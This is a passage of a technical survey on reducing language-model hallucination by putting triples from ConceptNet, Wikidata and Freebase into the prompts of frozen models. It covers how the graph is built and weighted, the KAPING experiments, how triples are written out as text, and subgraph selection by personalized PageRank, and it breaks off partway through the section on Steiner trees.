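# Grounding frozen language models in ConceptNet and other knowledge graphs to reduce hallucination

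## Hallucination, frozen models and the ConceptNet graph

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Its continuations are usually fluent and often correct, but the same process also produces fluent statements that are wrong or unfounded, which researchers call hallucinations. One way to reduce them is grounding, which means fetching relevant facts from outside the model and tying the answer to them. The facts may come from a collection of documents, a database or a knowledge graph, which stores facts as labelled links between things. ConceptNet is a public knowledge graph of everyday facts, such as that a dog has a tail. A system can ground a model in ConceptNet by putting facts into the prompt, the text the model receives before it begins its answer, without changing the model itself.

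### Two senses of hallucination

Hallucination covers two faults in a model's output. The output can be false, as when a model gives the wrong year for a battle, or it can lack support in the material supplied with the question, as when a summary includes a meeting that is not in the original article. Researchers usually call agreement with the world factuality, and agreement with the supplied material faithfulness.

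An answer can be faithful to the supplied material and still be false if that material is wrong. ConceptNet 5.8 contains the entry (one instance of a religious tract, DefinedAs, GPL), contributed by a single volunteer. The GPL is the General Public License, a legal text that sets the terms for copying free software, and the entry looks like a programmer's joke. If a system places this entry in a prompt as a fact and someone asks for an example of a religious tract, a model that answers "the GPL" is faithful to the entry but wrong. A checker that compares the answer only with the retrieved entry would pass it.

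The opposite case, a true statement that the supplied entry doesn't support, is just as easy to construct. The same graph holds (leather, IsA, a material). A model that receives this entry may add that tanners make leather from animal hides. This is true, but a strict test of faithfulness would count it as a hallucination because it isn't in the entry. A figure for "hallucination" therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the experimenters measured faithfulness or truth. Supplying facts most directly affects faithfulness, and whether it also makes answers truer depends on what is in the graph.

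### Frozen models and the prompt

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A frozen model's weights stay fixed. Users often can't change the weights because companies offer many of the strongest models only through an interface that takes in text and returns text. Even when the weights can be downloaded, further training takes hardware and skilled labour, and it can damage the model's existing abilities.

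Facts also change faster than models do. *Large Language Models, Knowledge Graphs and Search Engines* (2025) points out that developers retrain models only occasionally because of the cost, whereas a graph's maintainers can update it continuously and mark outdated facts as deprecated. However, if a graph has high standards, experts may need to check new facts before they are added, which takes time.

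Adding text to the prompt works because of the way a model generates. It produces an answer one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of a word), and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given everything that came before. Write *q* for the question, *K* for the retrieved facts and *w₁, w₂, …* for the tokens of the answer. The probability of a whole answer is then

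P(w₁ … wₙ | K, q) = P(w₁ | K, q) × P(w₂ | K, q, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | K, q, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The fixed weights determine the function P, but *K* appears in every factor on the right, so changing *K* changes the probabilities at every step. If *K* contains the sentence "People use towels for drying dishes" and the question is what the cloth beside the sink is for, an answer about dishes becomes more likely. Each token also depends on the tokens before it, so a fact that changes the start of an answer can change the rest. The weights still determine how much *K* counts against what the model learned in training, so a model may ignore a good fact or follow a bad one.

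Graph facts can also enter a frozen model as a soft prompt, a set of learned vectors (lists of numbers) used in place of ordinary text or beside it. *ConceptFormer* (2025) describes a method that turns nodes of Wikidata, a large factual graph, into such vectors. On one of its test sets, a single vector beat written-out graph facts by 88% on Hit@10, the share of cases in which the right answer is among the model's ten most likely continuations. The method saves a lot of prompt space, but it needs a model that accepts vectors as input, which text-only commercial interfaces do not. *Concept-Grounded Attention* (2026) describes a design that feeds the graph into attention, the part of the model that weighs tokens against one another, which requires changing the model's own computation.

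### Triples, hops and retrieval

A knowledge graph consists of nodes, which are things or concepts, and labelled links, which are relations between them. Each fact is a triple, written (head, relation, tail). Speer, Chin and Havasi (2016), in *ConceptNet 5.5*, write "a dog has a tail" as (dog, HasA, tail). The order usually matters. For example, (tail, HasA, dog) would mean "a tail has a dog", which is false.

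Triples that share a node form paths, and each step along a link is a hop. Speer and colleagues give an example with three triples: (car, UsedFor, driving), (driving, FormOf, drive) and (drive, HasPrerequisite, have license). A program can get from "car" to "have license" in three hops, although no single triple contains both.

Document retrieval usually selects passages whose wording or meaning resembles the question, and these passages include the context around each fact. Graph retrieval matches words in the question to nodes and follows their links, so it returns short, separate facts. It can also combine these facts to reach one that no single entry states. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) illustrates this with a chain from London to England to Europe. Most systems then write the triples out as text, as *Concept-Grounded Attention* notes,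 so a frozen model receives text in its prompt with either method.

### Where ConceptNet came from

The first large database of commonsense knowledge was Cyc, which began in 1984, according to *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025). Its builders expressed facts in formal logic, which takes training. Open Mind Common Sense, which the MIT Media Lab started in 1999, instead asked volunteers on the web for ordinary statements. By about 2009, more than 16,000 people had contributed over 700,000 English facts, according to *Stereotypical gender actions can be extracted from Web text* (2025). Some of the entries are useless, such as one that places "preserve" at the location "do what".

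ConceptNet began as a machine-readable version of those sentences, which software parsed into nodes and links. Liu and Singh (2004) counted 1.6 million assertions in the original release, about 1.25 million of them generic associations between ideas. The rest were more specific. That proportion matters because a bare association gives a language model much less to work with than a statement of what a thing is for or where people keep it.

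### What the graph contains

By version 5.5 the graph had outgrown its volunteers. Speer and colleagues built it from seven kinds of source:

- Open Mind Common Sense and its sister projects in other languages
- Wiktionary, the volunteer-written dictionary
- online games whose players supply everyday facts as they play
- Open Multilingual WordNet, which groups words by meaning
- JMDict, a Japanese dictionary with translations
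- OpenCyc, a hierarchy of categories from Cyc
- a part of DBpedia, a graph of facts from Wikipedia

A single node can draw on nearly all of ConceptNet's sources. The page for *towel* lists eight, counting the English, French and German editions of Wiktionary separately.

ConceptNet has over 21 million links and over 8 million nodes. About 1.5 million of the nodes are English, and 83 languages have at least 10,000 nodes each. Wiktionary alone accounts for 18.1 million of the links, and these are mostly synonyms, translations and word forms. The everyday statements come largely from the volunteers and the games. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics describes AscentKB, its own collection of 8.9 million commonsense assertions, as about 19 times larger than ConceptNet when material such as lexical relations is excluded. That would give ConceptNet roughly 470,000 commonsense assertions. The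 comparison may well cover only English, but even so, the commonsense knowledge a model could use is a small fraction of the graph.

A node in ConceptNet is a word or short phrase in a given language, usually with no indication of which meaning is intended. The software lowercases each term and joins its words with underscores, so "United States" becomes "united_states". Earlier versions also reduced English words to a base form, which merged "drive" with "driving" and turned "United States" into "unite_state". Version 5.5 keeps the forms separate and links them with the relation FormOf. A program that looks up only the exact word in a question may therefore miss facts stored under another form of that word.

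The links use a core set of 36 relations, whatever language the words are in. Seven are symmetric, so direction makes no difference. The table shows five relations that differ a good deal in how much they assert.

| Relation | What it asserts | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| IsA | The head is a kind or instance of the tail | (leather, IsA, a material) |
| UsedFor | People use the head for the tail | (net, UsedFor, catching fish) |
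| CapableOf | The head can do the tail | (spider, CapableOf, spin webs) |
| AtLocation | One can find the head at the tail | (apple, AtLocation, apple tree) |
| RelatedTo | The two have some connection | (coffee, RelatedTo, mug) |

RelatedTo is the weakest of the five relations. It links coffee to mugs without specifying how they are related, so it neither supports nor contradicts most sentences about them. Speer and colleagues report that specific relations such as UsedFor tend to join common words, while rarer words have mainly general links such as RelatedTo and Synonym. The graph is therefore least informative about rarer words, where it might have helped a model more.

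### What the weights measure

Every link in ConceptNet has a number called its weight, which is unrelated to the weights inside a language model. In reply to Liu's (2015) question on the project's mailing list, *Can anyone tell me the meaning of the weight value in ConceptNet?*, Speer confirmed that a link gains weight when several people or sources supply it. A year later, Speer added that the weight is the sum of the contributions from all supporting sources, and that the code for importing each source sets those contributions ad hoc.

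Another participant, Dimitris Diochnos, went through that code and the data in 2018 and found that the weight was usually 1.0 for assertions inherited from the older ConceptNet 4, 0.25 or 1.0 for Wiktionary, and 1.0 or 2.0 for WordNet. Weights for assertions from Verbosity, one of the games, ranged from 0.1 to 15.414. The weight is therefore not a probability that the statement is true, and a 2 from one source may not mean the same as a 2 from another.

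An edge's weight still has some use as a record of agreement. In the edge list of ConceptNet 5.8, seven volunteers support "leather is a material", which has a weight of 4.9, and one supports the joke about the religious tract, which has a weight of 1.0. But "morning is a subset of day" also has a weight of 1.0, so no threshold on the weight can remove the joke and keep this true statement. The copy of the volunteers' sentences on Hugging Face repeats the developers' warning that the sentences are "not necessarily true, useful, or appropriate".

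### The state of the project

ConceptNet is now essentially a fixed resource. The last release on the project's blog, version 5.8 of May 2020, made only modest changes to the data. It removed many offensive and obsolete definitions from Wiktionary and updated the French and German dictionary entries. The English entries were not updated because Wiktionary's formatting had changed and the project's software could no longer parse it. In April 2021, Speer left Luminoso, the company that had maintained the graph, and wrote that "ConceptNet will continue" but that Speer could no longer update that copy of the site (Speer, 2021). The project's GitHub account, commonsense, listed the last change to the main program as January 2023.

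ConceptNet's public query service received more than 250,000 requests a day in 2019, at the time of version 5.7. It is unclear how dependable the service is now, but a downloaded file avoids the problem. PyKEEN, a software library for machine learning on graphs, fetches the 2019 file of version 5.7, and the September 2026 study with the London example, *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, also uses 5.7. The argument that a graph is easier to keep current than a model therefore applies to ConceptNet only in principle. The graph's age matters less than it would for a graph of office-holders, because facts about everyday things such as towels and dogs have changed little, but objects and habits that became ordinary after 2020 are likely to be missing.

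### Factual graphs and ATOMIC

Unlike ConceptNet, most of the best-known knowledge graphs, including Wikidata, DBpedia and Freebase, chiefly describe named things such as people, places, companies and films. A typical triple is (Paris, capital of, France). Volunteers edit Wikidata, software extracts DBpedia from the summary boxes of Wikipedia articles, and Google bought Freebase in 2010 and later closed it. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* points out that the commercially successful graphs, including Google's, have sidestepped everyday commonsense knowledge. Wikidata gives each thing its own identifier, so Paris in France and Paris in Texas are separate nodes, whereas ConceptNet's nodes are words. ConceptNet does contain some facts about named things, because it imports some of DBpedia and its volunteers also entered statements about Brooklyn and Hong Kong.

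ATOMIC, which Maarten Sap and colleagues released in 2019, is a commonsense graph like ConceptNet but is built around events. Its heads are short event descriptions, such as "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment", and its tails give likely causes, effects and reactions, such as PersonY feeling flattered. ConceptNet has some similar relations, such as Causes and MotivatedByGoal, but ATOMIC is better suited to looking up how people will probably react to something.

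The kind of graph also affects how well researchers can measure hallucination. A question about the capital of France has one right answer, so an experimenter can score a model's reply automatically. Everyday facts are generalisations with exceptions. Spiders can spin webs, but many species catch prey without one, and people use towels both to dry dishes and to lie on at the beach. An answer that differs from the ConceptNet triple may still be good. Experiments with commonsense graphs therefore often use multiple-choice questions, which measure whether the model picks the expected option, not how many false statements it would make in free text.

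## Adding retrieved triples to a prompt, step by step

The simplest way to ground a frozen model in a graph is to look up facts about the things in the question, keep the few that seem most relevant and write them above the question in the prompt. Nothing in the system needs further training. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. A program finds the graph nodes that correspond to words or names in the question.
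2. It collects every triple in which one of those nodes is the head or the tail.
3. It turns each triple into a short piece of text, which researchers call verbalisation.
4. A small separate model converts the question and each triple's text into embeddings, lists of numbers that lie close together when two texts have similar meanings.
5. The program scores each triple by its closeness to the question and keeps the *K* best.
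6. It puts the text of those triples before the question, adds a line of instruction and passes the whole prompt to the frozen model, which generates an answer.

A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. If e(q) is the embedding of the question and e(t) that of a triple, then

sim(q, t) = e(q) · e(t) / (‖e(q)‖ ‖e(t)‖)

The score is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little to do with each other. *F* denotes the *K* triples with the highest scores. (*K* stood for the facts themselves in the earlier formula, but from here on it is the number of facts, as is usual in work on retrieval.) The frozen model then produces an answer *a* with probability P(a | F, q), computed token by token as before. Without retrieval, the probability would be P(a | q). The method helps with a question only if *F* makes a correct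 answer more likely, which can be tested by running the same model on the same questions with and without the facts.

The ranking in steps 4 and 5 matters because some nodes have many triples. *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Prompting for Zero-Shot Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (Baek, Aji and Saffari, 2023) gives the example of the film *Poseidon*, which has 60 triples in Wikidata. Most of them, such as its genre and release date, are useless for a question about the cast. For 27% of the questions in one of the paper's test sets, the graph returned more than 1,000 triples.

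### A ConceptNet example

Suppose someone asks, "Where do people usually keep a spare blanket?" The program matches "blanket" and "spare" to nodes in ConceptNet. "People" and "keep" probably have nodes too, so a practical system skips very common words. The six candidate triples below are illustrations in ConceptNet's format, and the similarity scores are invented.

| Candidate triple | Score (illustrative) | Kept with *K* = 3 |
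|---|---|---|
| (blanket, AtLocation, closet) | 0.71 | yes |
| (blanket, AtLocation, bed) | 0.66 | yes |
| (blanket, UsedFor, keeping warm) | 0.48 | yes |
| (blanket, IsA, bedding) | 0.45 | no |
| (blanket, RelatedTo, snow) | 0.27 | no |
| (spare, RelatedTo, bowling) | 0.12 | no |

The program writes the three survivors as sentences and puts the most relevant one nearest the question. The finished prompt is:

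> These facts may help answer the question.  
> One use for a blanket is keeping warm.  
> One place for a blanket is a bed.  
> One place for a blanket is a closet.  
> Where do people usually keep a spare blanket?

The ranking has removed the bowling triple, which was retrieved because a "spare" is also a score in bowling. The prompt still doesn't settle the question, because a blanket can be in a closet or on a bed, and nothing in the three sentences distinguishes a spare blanket from one in use. The model has to supply that distinction from its weights. The facts do make "closet" and "bed" more likely than, say, "garage".

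The prompt includes the sentence about warmth only because *K* is fixed. The program keeps three triples even if only one or none of them is useful. If ConceptNet had no link from blankets to closets, the prompt would contain facts about beds, warmth and bedding, and a model that relied on it would probably answer "on a bed". Requiring a minimum score would remove some irrelevant triples, but it could also remove a useful one that is worded differently from the question.

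*Navigating Semantic Relations* (2025) notes that ConceptNet allows several links with different labels between the same two nodes. A link such as (blanket, RelatedTo, bed) could therefore take one of the three places while adding almost nothing to (blanket, AtLocation, bed).

### KAPING on Freebase and Wikidata

Baek and colleagues called their version KAPING, from "Knowledge-Augmented language model PromptING", and tested it on factual graphs, not on ConceptNet. One of their examples asks which member of the pop group the Black Eyed Peas appeared in *Poseidon*. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, answered "Tariq Ali". The researchers then added three triples, which listed Fergie and Kim Hill as members of the group and Fergie as a member of the cast, and the model answered "Fergie". Neither triple about Fergie answers the question alone, so the model had to combine them.

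They considered only triples one hop from the things named in the question. For the main experiment, they ranked these triples with MPNet, an existing embedding model, and kept the top ten. They tested eleven frozen models from the T5, T0, OPT, GPT-3 and AlexaTM families, ranging from 0.8 billion to 175 billion weights.

The questions came from two collections, WebQuestionsSP and Mintaka. WebQuestionsSP contains questions that people typed into Google, with answers from Freebase. The researchers also tested it with Wikidata by mapping identifiers between the two graphs. Crowdworkers wrote Mintaka's questions for use with Wikidata, including some that involve comparisons, counts and superlatives. After removing questions whose answers had no usable name, the researchers had 1,582 questions for WebQuestionsSP with Freebase, 1,466 for WebQuestionsSP with Wikidata and 2,814 for Mintaka.

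The KAPING paper compares its method with four alternatives: no facts, ten random triples about the entities in the question, ten triples with the graph's most common relations, and facts the model itself wrote before answering. The table gives the average accuracy of the eleven models, in per cent.

| Facts in the prompt | WebQuestionsSP, Freebase | WebQuestionsSP, Wikidata | Mintaka, Wikidata |
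|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.55 | 32.85 | 26.16 |
| Random triples | 37.22 | 38.27 | 28.22 |
| Triples with common relations | 33.48 | 34.83 | 27.95 |
| Facts written by the model | 22.67 | 26.42 | 22.41 |
| KAPING | 47.94 | 50.69 | 32.27 |

KAPING did best on all three, but random triples produced a surprising share of its gain over prompts with no facts. On WebQuestionsSP with Freebase, they raised accuracy by 7.67 points, about two fifths of KAPING's gain of 18.39. Much of this may be luck, since ten random triples included a correct answer for 25.09% of those questions, compared with 60.56% for the ten MPNet retrieved. Facts the models generated themselves lowered the averages, presumably because they came from the same weights as the wrong answers.

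The accuracy measure was lenient because it counted an answer as correct if the name of a correct entity, or a known alias, appeared anywhere in it, even alongside several false statements. Baek and colleagues therefore also read 30 replies from each of four models. With facts in the prompt, the number of replies that were correct throughout rose from 22 to 26 for the largest GPT-3 model and from 7 to 17 for the T0 model with 3 billion weights. The sample is small, but the automatic scores also rose.

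Martino, Iannelli and Truong (2023), in *Knowledge Injection to Counter Large Language Model (LLM) Hallucination*, counted individual statements instead. Their models wrote replies to customer reviews, with or without facts from a graph of business information. With the facts, correct statements per reply rose from 0.61 to 1.86, while incorrect ones fell only from 0.23 to 0.19. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) their models for the task, so the result may not carry over to frozen ones.

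### Model size

The KAPING averages hide large differences between models. The next table shows accuracy without and with the retrieved facts for three of the eleven.

| Model | WebQuestionsSP, Freebase | WebQuestionsSP, Wikidata | Mintaka, Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0, 3 billion weights | 21.43 → 52.28 | 24.56 → 49.86 | 14.75 → 20.68 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 44.63 → 60.37 | 48.50 → 60.44 | 34.65 → 35.61 |
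| GPT-3, 175 billion | 63.59 → 73.89 | 67.60 → 69.58 | 56.33 → 56.86 |

On Mintaka, the retrieved facts raised the largest model's accuracy by only half a point, and random triples lowered it to 51.56. Baek and colleagues' explanation is that smaller models generally have more to gain from facts in the prompt because they can't store as many in their weights. A large model can already answer many of the questions correctly, and on those the added facts can't improve accuracy but can cause errors.

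That explanation is plausible but incomplete. The smaller GPT-3 model also gained less than a point on Mintaka, although it had far more room to improve. Retrieval was part of the problem there, since the ten triples MPNet retrieved included a correct answer for only 25.44% of the questions.

WebQuestionsSP with Wikidata shows the effect of model size more clearly, because retrieval worked much better and both GPT-3 models received the same facts. The smaller model gained 11.94 points and the larger gained 1.98. However, the larger model gained 10.30 points when the facts came from Freebase. It isn't clear why, but one possible reason is that the test's answers also come from Freebase, so Freebase triples would tend to match them closely, including in how names are spelled.

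Retrieved triples can therefore still help a bigger model, but they need to supply facts it lacks. Facts like ConceptNet's entries about towels and dogs appear many times in a large model's training data, so ConceptNet would probably help such a model less than a graph of obscure or recent facts would. KAPING's experiments didn't test this.

With facts from Freebase, AlexaTM scored 67.67% with 20 billion weights, while GPT-3 scored 63.59% with 175 billion weights and no added facts. For someone who could run only the smaller model, retrieval therefore helped more than switching to a model almost nine times as large would have.

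### Retrieval misses

Overall accuracy depends on what happens when retrieval finds the answer and what happens when it doesn't. If *c* is the share of questions for which the retrieved triples contain a correct answer, then

accuracy = c × A_hit + (1 − c) × A_miss

where A_hit and A_miss are the model's accuracy in the two cases. Baek and colleagues split the results of the smaller GPT-3 model in this way. When the triples contained an answer, accuracy rose well above the no-facts baseline. When they didn't, it fell below the baseline on the same questions, so the model would have done better with no facts at all. It apparently treated the irrelevant triples as a list to choose from.

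The wording of the instruction changes how strongly this happens. KAPING's standard prompt introduced the triples as facts "meaningful to answer the question", and the largest GPT-3 model scored 74.16% on hits and 42.80% on misses. When the prompt instead said the facts "might be" meaningful, the score fell by 1.25 points on hits, to 72.91%, and rose by 8.58 points on misses, to 51.38%. By the formula above, the more cautious wording raises overall accuracy whenever retrieval misses more than about 13% of the time. With ten triples, retrieval missed far more often than that on every test set, from 36% of questions on WebQuestionsSP with Wikidata to 75% on Mintaka. The exact break-even point applies only to this model and wording, but adding "might be" to a prompt is easy.

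Other small changes in wording affected scores. With facts from Freebase, one OPT model scored 43.93% when the prompt labelled the question and answer, and 34.07% when the prompt began "Please answer the following question". The researchers tried both forms and reported the better result, so the main figures are slightly inflated.

### What the graph puts within reach

Ranking could not retrieve an answer that was missing from the candidate triples, and only 40% of the Mintaka questions had an answer within one hop of the entities they named. Including triples two hops away raised the share to 62%, but also added many more irrelevant triples. MPNet mostly failed to pick out the additional answers, and the share of questions with an answer in its top ten rose only from 25.44% to 26.65%.

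Even the 40% is optimistic, because Baek and colleagues took the entities from labels that came with the test questions, whereas a real system has to find them itself. When the researchers used an automatic entity linker called ReFinED, the share of Mintaka questions answerable within one hop fell to 22%. The OPT model with 13 billion weights had improved from 26.83% to 33.37% with the labelled entities, but it reached only 28.39% with automatic linking, so roughly three quarters of the benefit was lost at the first step of the procedure.

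With ConceptNet, a system seldom has to decide which of several people called George Wilson a question is about, but the node it finds may mix facts about several meanings of a word, as with the bowling "spare".

The gain also depended on the kind of question. Average accuracy on Mintaka's counting questions rose from 18.81% to 31.88%, but on superlative questions it barely changed, from 17.81% to 18.10%. A superlative such as "the longest" may require a figure for every candidate, and ten triples about the thing named in the question are unlikely to include them all.

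### Number, order and altered facts

Most models did best with five or ten triples. The accuracy of the OPT models dropped a good deal with 15 or 30. The order of the triples made little difference, except that on WebQuestionsSP, OPT tended to name whatever appeared first in the prompt.

Baek and colleagues also tried adding solved examples to the prompt, each with its own retrieved facts. This mostly hurt performance, although solved examples often help a model understand a task. With three examples, the T0 model with 11 billion weights fell from 58.73% to 43.45% on WebQuestionsSP with Wikidata, probably because it confused the examples' facts with those for the real question.

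Triples have the advantage of being short. Adding ten of them made the smallest OPT model take 1.89 times as long to answer, whereas adding ten web documents made it take 6.44 times as long. Ten documents didn't fit into the input of the T5 and T0 models. Current models accept far longer prompts, so the advantage of triples is now mainly lower cost and faster answers.

The researchers also asked GPT-3 where the musician Alex Chilton died. Without triples from the graph, it replied that he had died in a car accident in 1979. With them, it correctly gave New Orleans, March 2010 and a heart attack. The researchers then deliberately changed the triples to Los Angeles, September 2000 and pancreatic cancer, and the model repeated all three. They present this as evidence that one can update a model's answers without retraining it. This is a single case, and the model would have repeated an error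 in the graph just as readily.

### The procedure on newer models

KAPING's models are old, and the largest gained least on all three tests. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, ran a related experiment on six much newer models: GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each of 125 questions, Canedo assembled 50 Wikidata triples using a correct database query rather than a retriever. The triples included the path towards the answer and other true facts about nearby entities. The experiment therefore tests what models do with facts once a system has found them. Answers were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and extra words.

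When the models could combine the facts with their own knowledge, F1 was 0.699 higher than when they answered from memory on one-hop questions, and 0.234 higher on two-hop questions. There was no measurable difference on three-hop questions, and F1 was 0.120 lower on four-hop questions. The four-hop figure comes from only 12 questions, and the supplied triples contained the answer to just four of them.

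So newer models can still gain a great deal, at least on simple questions about named things. The weaker results on longer paths are harder to interpret because the longer questions came from a different dataset, QALD. The triples contained the answer in only 16 of 43 QALD cases, compared with 76 of 82 for LC-QuAD, the source of all the one- and two-hop questions. The models also already knew more of the QALD answers, with an F1 of 0.427 from memory against 0.231 on LC-QuAD. This resembles the pattern on Mintaka, where strong memory and poor coverage left little to gain.

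The runs with and without facts also used different instructions, which complicates the comparison. Canedo had already retracted an earlier finding, that facts appeared to do harm on three- and four-hop questions, for this reason. In that comparison, only the models given facts had to answer solely from the prompt, while the others could use their memory. When both groups had the same restriction, facts helped on questions of up to three hops, and the four-hop result was inconclusive.

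The newer models respond differently from KAPING's to the number of triples. Their accuracy stayed flat as Canedo went from only the triples on the answer path to 50 triples, and in a separate test it did not change between 50 and 200. The order of the triples made no measurable difference either. These tests always kept the answer path in the prompt, whereas a real retriever often misses it, which is a reason to use a larger *K* with a newer model. On Mintaka, going from ten triples to 30 would have raised the share of questions with an answer in the prompt from 25.44% to 35.43%, and Canedo's results suggest that the extra irrelevant triples would do little harm.

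Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *KG-Guard*, found that a model can still make many errors when given facts from a graph. They used KAPING's prompting method with Llama-4-Scout, an open-weight model from Meta, but gave it a connected piece of Freebase for each question instead of the ten most similar triples. Software limited the model's answers to nodes in that piece of the graph or "unknown". The model could still choose the wrong node, and 46.2% of the entries in its answers were wrong on the WebQuestionsSP test questions, as were 55.1% on a harder set, ComplexWebQuestions. The study didn't test the model without the facts, so these figures don't show how much the facts helped.

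Newer systems also outperform KAPING at answering questions from a knowledge graph. *TRACE* (2026) lists KAPING at 72.4% on WebQuestionsSP, against 91.6% for a system that uses GPT-4.1 to explore the graph one relation at a time. Some of that gap may come from the choice of language model, but following relations also lets a system reach answers more than one hop away.

### Turning triples into text

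The models in these experiments could use the facts only as text, so a mistake in verbalising a triple can spoil it even if the retriever chose correctly. A program can copy the triple unchanged, insert its head and tail into a sentence template for its relation, or ask a language model to write a sentence. Among more elaborate systems, KnowGPT picks a prompt format for each question (*Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs*, 2025), and Pirrò's replaces the text with learned vectors (*The Graph Language*, 2026).

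Copying raw triples into the prompt can work as well as rewriting them as sentences. Baek and colleagues compared raw triples with sentences from a trained graph-to-text model, using WebQuestionsSP with Wikidata. The T0 model with 11 billion weights scored 58.73% with raw triples and 53.21% with sentences. An OPT model scored nearly the same with both, and a T5 model did slightly better with sentences. Retrieval was also a little more accurate with raw triples. The researchers suspect that the graph-to-text model sometimes changed the meaning of a triple.

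Readable relation names seem to matter more than grammar. Canedo wrote the same triples in seven formats, from simple prose to computer notations. On one-hop questions, the five formats that spelled out relation names scored within 0.021 F1 of one another. The two that gave only Wikidata's codes, such as P166 for "award received", did much worse, widening the spread to 0.234. ConceptNet's labels, such as UsedFor and AtLocation, are already close to English, so they should cause less trouble than Wikidata's codes.

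The format also affected the evidence that models cited. Canedo's main prompt asked them to list the triples they had used. With prose, 9.8% of the cited triples didn't match anything in the prompt, compared with 20.2% with RDF/XML, one of the two formats with bare codes. These mismatches are hallucinations in the sense that they are unfaithful to the prompt, and they can occur even when the answer is correct.

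Asking a language model to write the sentences carries a different risk, that it will change a triple's meaning. *OMNIA* (Ieng, Sahri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proposes missing triples for a graph and then asks a language model whether they are true. The researchers gave Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, 500 proposed triples based on part of Wikidata, some of them false. Given a plain instruction to transform each triple into a sentence, the model wrote 462 faithful sentences. It changed the meaning in the other 38 cases, or about 8%, and the researchers found that it tended to rewrite false triples as plausible statements.

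They then instructed the model more explicitly to transform the triple whether or not it was valid, and not to rephrase false facts or use negative constructions. With this instruction, all 500 sentences were faithful.

An 8% error rate adds up when a prompt contains several facts. If errors were independent, a prompt with ten triples would have about a 55% chance of containing at least one miswritten sentence. The error rate would probably be lower for a well-checked graph, because many of the triples in this test were machine-made guesses. But this type of error is a problem for grounding, because a model that "corrects" a triple replaces the graph's content with its own. If the graph was right and the model wrong, the prompt loses the fact that the system retrieved.

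Changing a triple's form can also change whether a model accepts it as true. Ieng and colleagues describe a false triple, based on WordNet, that placed the pistachio tree in the wrong plant family. Mistral-7B rejected it as a triple but accepted it as an English sentence. The model judged raw triples more accurately than sentences across the WordNet test, but did better with sentences on the Wikidata test. The researchers attribute this to WordNet's unusual node names, which end in codes such as "n.01". ConceptNet's nodes are mostly ordinary words and phrases, so sentences are probably safe there. A fixed template for each of its 36 relations would produce them without a language model, though some would have clumsy grammar.

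## Choosing which triples to keep

KAPING looked only one hop from the things named in the question. Searching further is hard because the number of candidates grows steeply with distance. If every node had 30 links, a program would reach 30 nodes in one hop, about 900 in two and about 27,000 in three. ConceptNet averages only about five links per node, but a link is more likely to lead to a node with many links than to one with few, so a search soon reaches common words that lead to a large part of the graph.

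Factual graphs are bigger still. *Efficient LLM-based Subgraph Retrieval for Multi-Hop Knowledge Base Question Answering* (2026) puts Freebase at about 68 million entities and a billion relations. In *G-Retriever*, He, Tian and colleagues (2024) used the part of Freebase within two hops of the entities in each WebQuestionsSP question. These subgraphs averaged 1,371 nodes and 4,252 links, or about 100,000 tokens when written out as text. They also found that a model could answer better with the question alone than with the graph added.

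Wagner, Kitzelmann and Boersch (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination by Integrating Knowledge Graphs into LLM Inference*, reviewed nine systems and found three broad ways of moving through a graph. Some systems choose a sequence of relations in advance and follow it. Others build a selection step by step, and the rest collect all the links around a node, then choose among them. The methods for choosing range from simple arithmetic on the graph's links to neural networks trained on thousands of labelled questions.

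### Personalized PageRank

PageRank is the method Google first used to rank web pages by the links between them. The personalized version measures how close each node is to a chosen set of starting nodes, such as those matched to words in the question. It imagines a walker who moves around the graph at random. At each step, the walker jumps back to a starting node with probability *r*, and otherwise follows a random link from the current node. A node's score is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run:

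p(v) = r × s(v) + (1 − r) × Σ p(u) / d(u)

Here s(v) is the probability that a jump lands on node *v*, the sum runs over the neighbours *u* of *v*, and d(u) is the number of links at *u*. A program keeps the highest-scoring nodes and the triples that join them.

The three triples that connect "car" to "have license" in ConceptNet make a small example. Adding (car, AtLocation, garage) gives five nodes in a line:

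garage – car – driving – drive – have license

Suppose someone asks, "What does a person need before taking a car on the road?" The program matches only "car", so every jump returns there. With *r* = ½ and links that work in both directions, the formula gives five equations:

p(garage) = ¼ p(car)  
p(car) = ½ + ½ p(garage) + ¼ p(driving)  
p(driving) = ¼ p(car) + ¼ p(drive)  
p(drive) = ¼ p(driving) + ½ p(have license)  
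p(have license) = ¼ p(drive)

Substituting the last equation into the one above it gives p(drive) = 2/7 p(driving), and another substitution gives p(driving) = 7/26 p(car). The second equation then becomes p(car) = 13/21, or about 0.619, and the other scores follow. The table also gives the scores when half the jumps go to "have license".

| Node | All jumps to "car" | Half to "car", half to "have license" |
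|---|---|---|
| car | 0.619 | 0.321 |
| driving | 0.167 | 0.125 |
| garage | 0.155 | 0.080 |
| drive | 0.048 | 0.179 |
| have license | 0.012 | 0.295 |

If all jumps go to "car", a program that kept three nodes would include the garage in the model's input and leave out the licence. A smaller *r* lets the walker go further and narrows the gap between their scores, but on this graph "garage" always scores higher because it is closer to "car". Once the program has chosen the starting nodes, the question has no further effect on the scores.

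When "have license" is also a starting node, the four nodes on the path to the answer now take the top four places, and "garage" comes last. This is possible in a multiple-choice test because the test lists the candidate answers, but ordinary questions don't come with candidate answers.

### The prize-collecting Steiner tree

A Steiner tree is the network with the lowest total edge weight that connects a given set of points. In the prize-collecting version, each point has a prize, and the network may leave out a point if reaching it would add more weight than its prize. Xiaoxin He and colleagues use this method to balance the relevance of the retrieved subgraph against its size.

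Their program first compares the embedding of the question with those of all nodes and links. The most similar node receives a prize of *k*, the next *k* − 1, and so on down to 1, and all other nodes receive 0. Links receive prizes in the same way. With a fixed cost *C* for each link, the program looks for the connected piece of the graph *S* that has the highest value of

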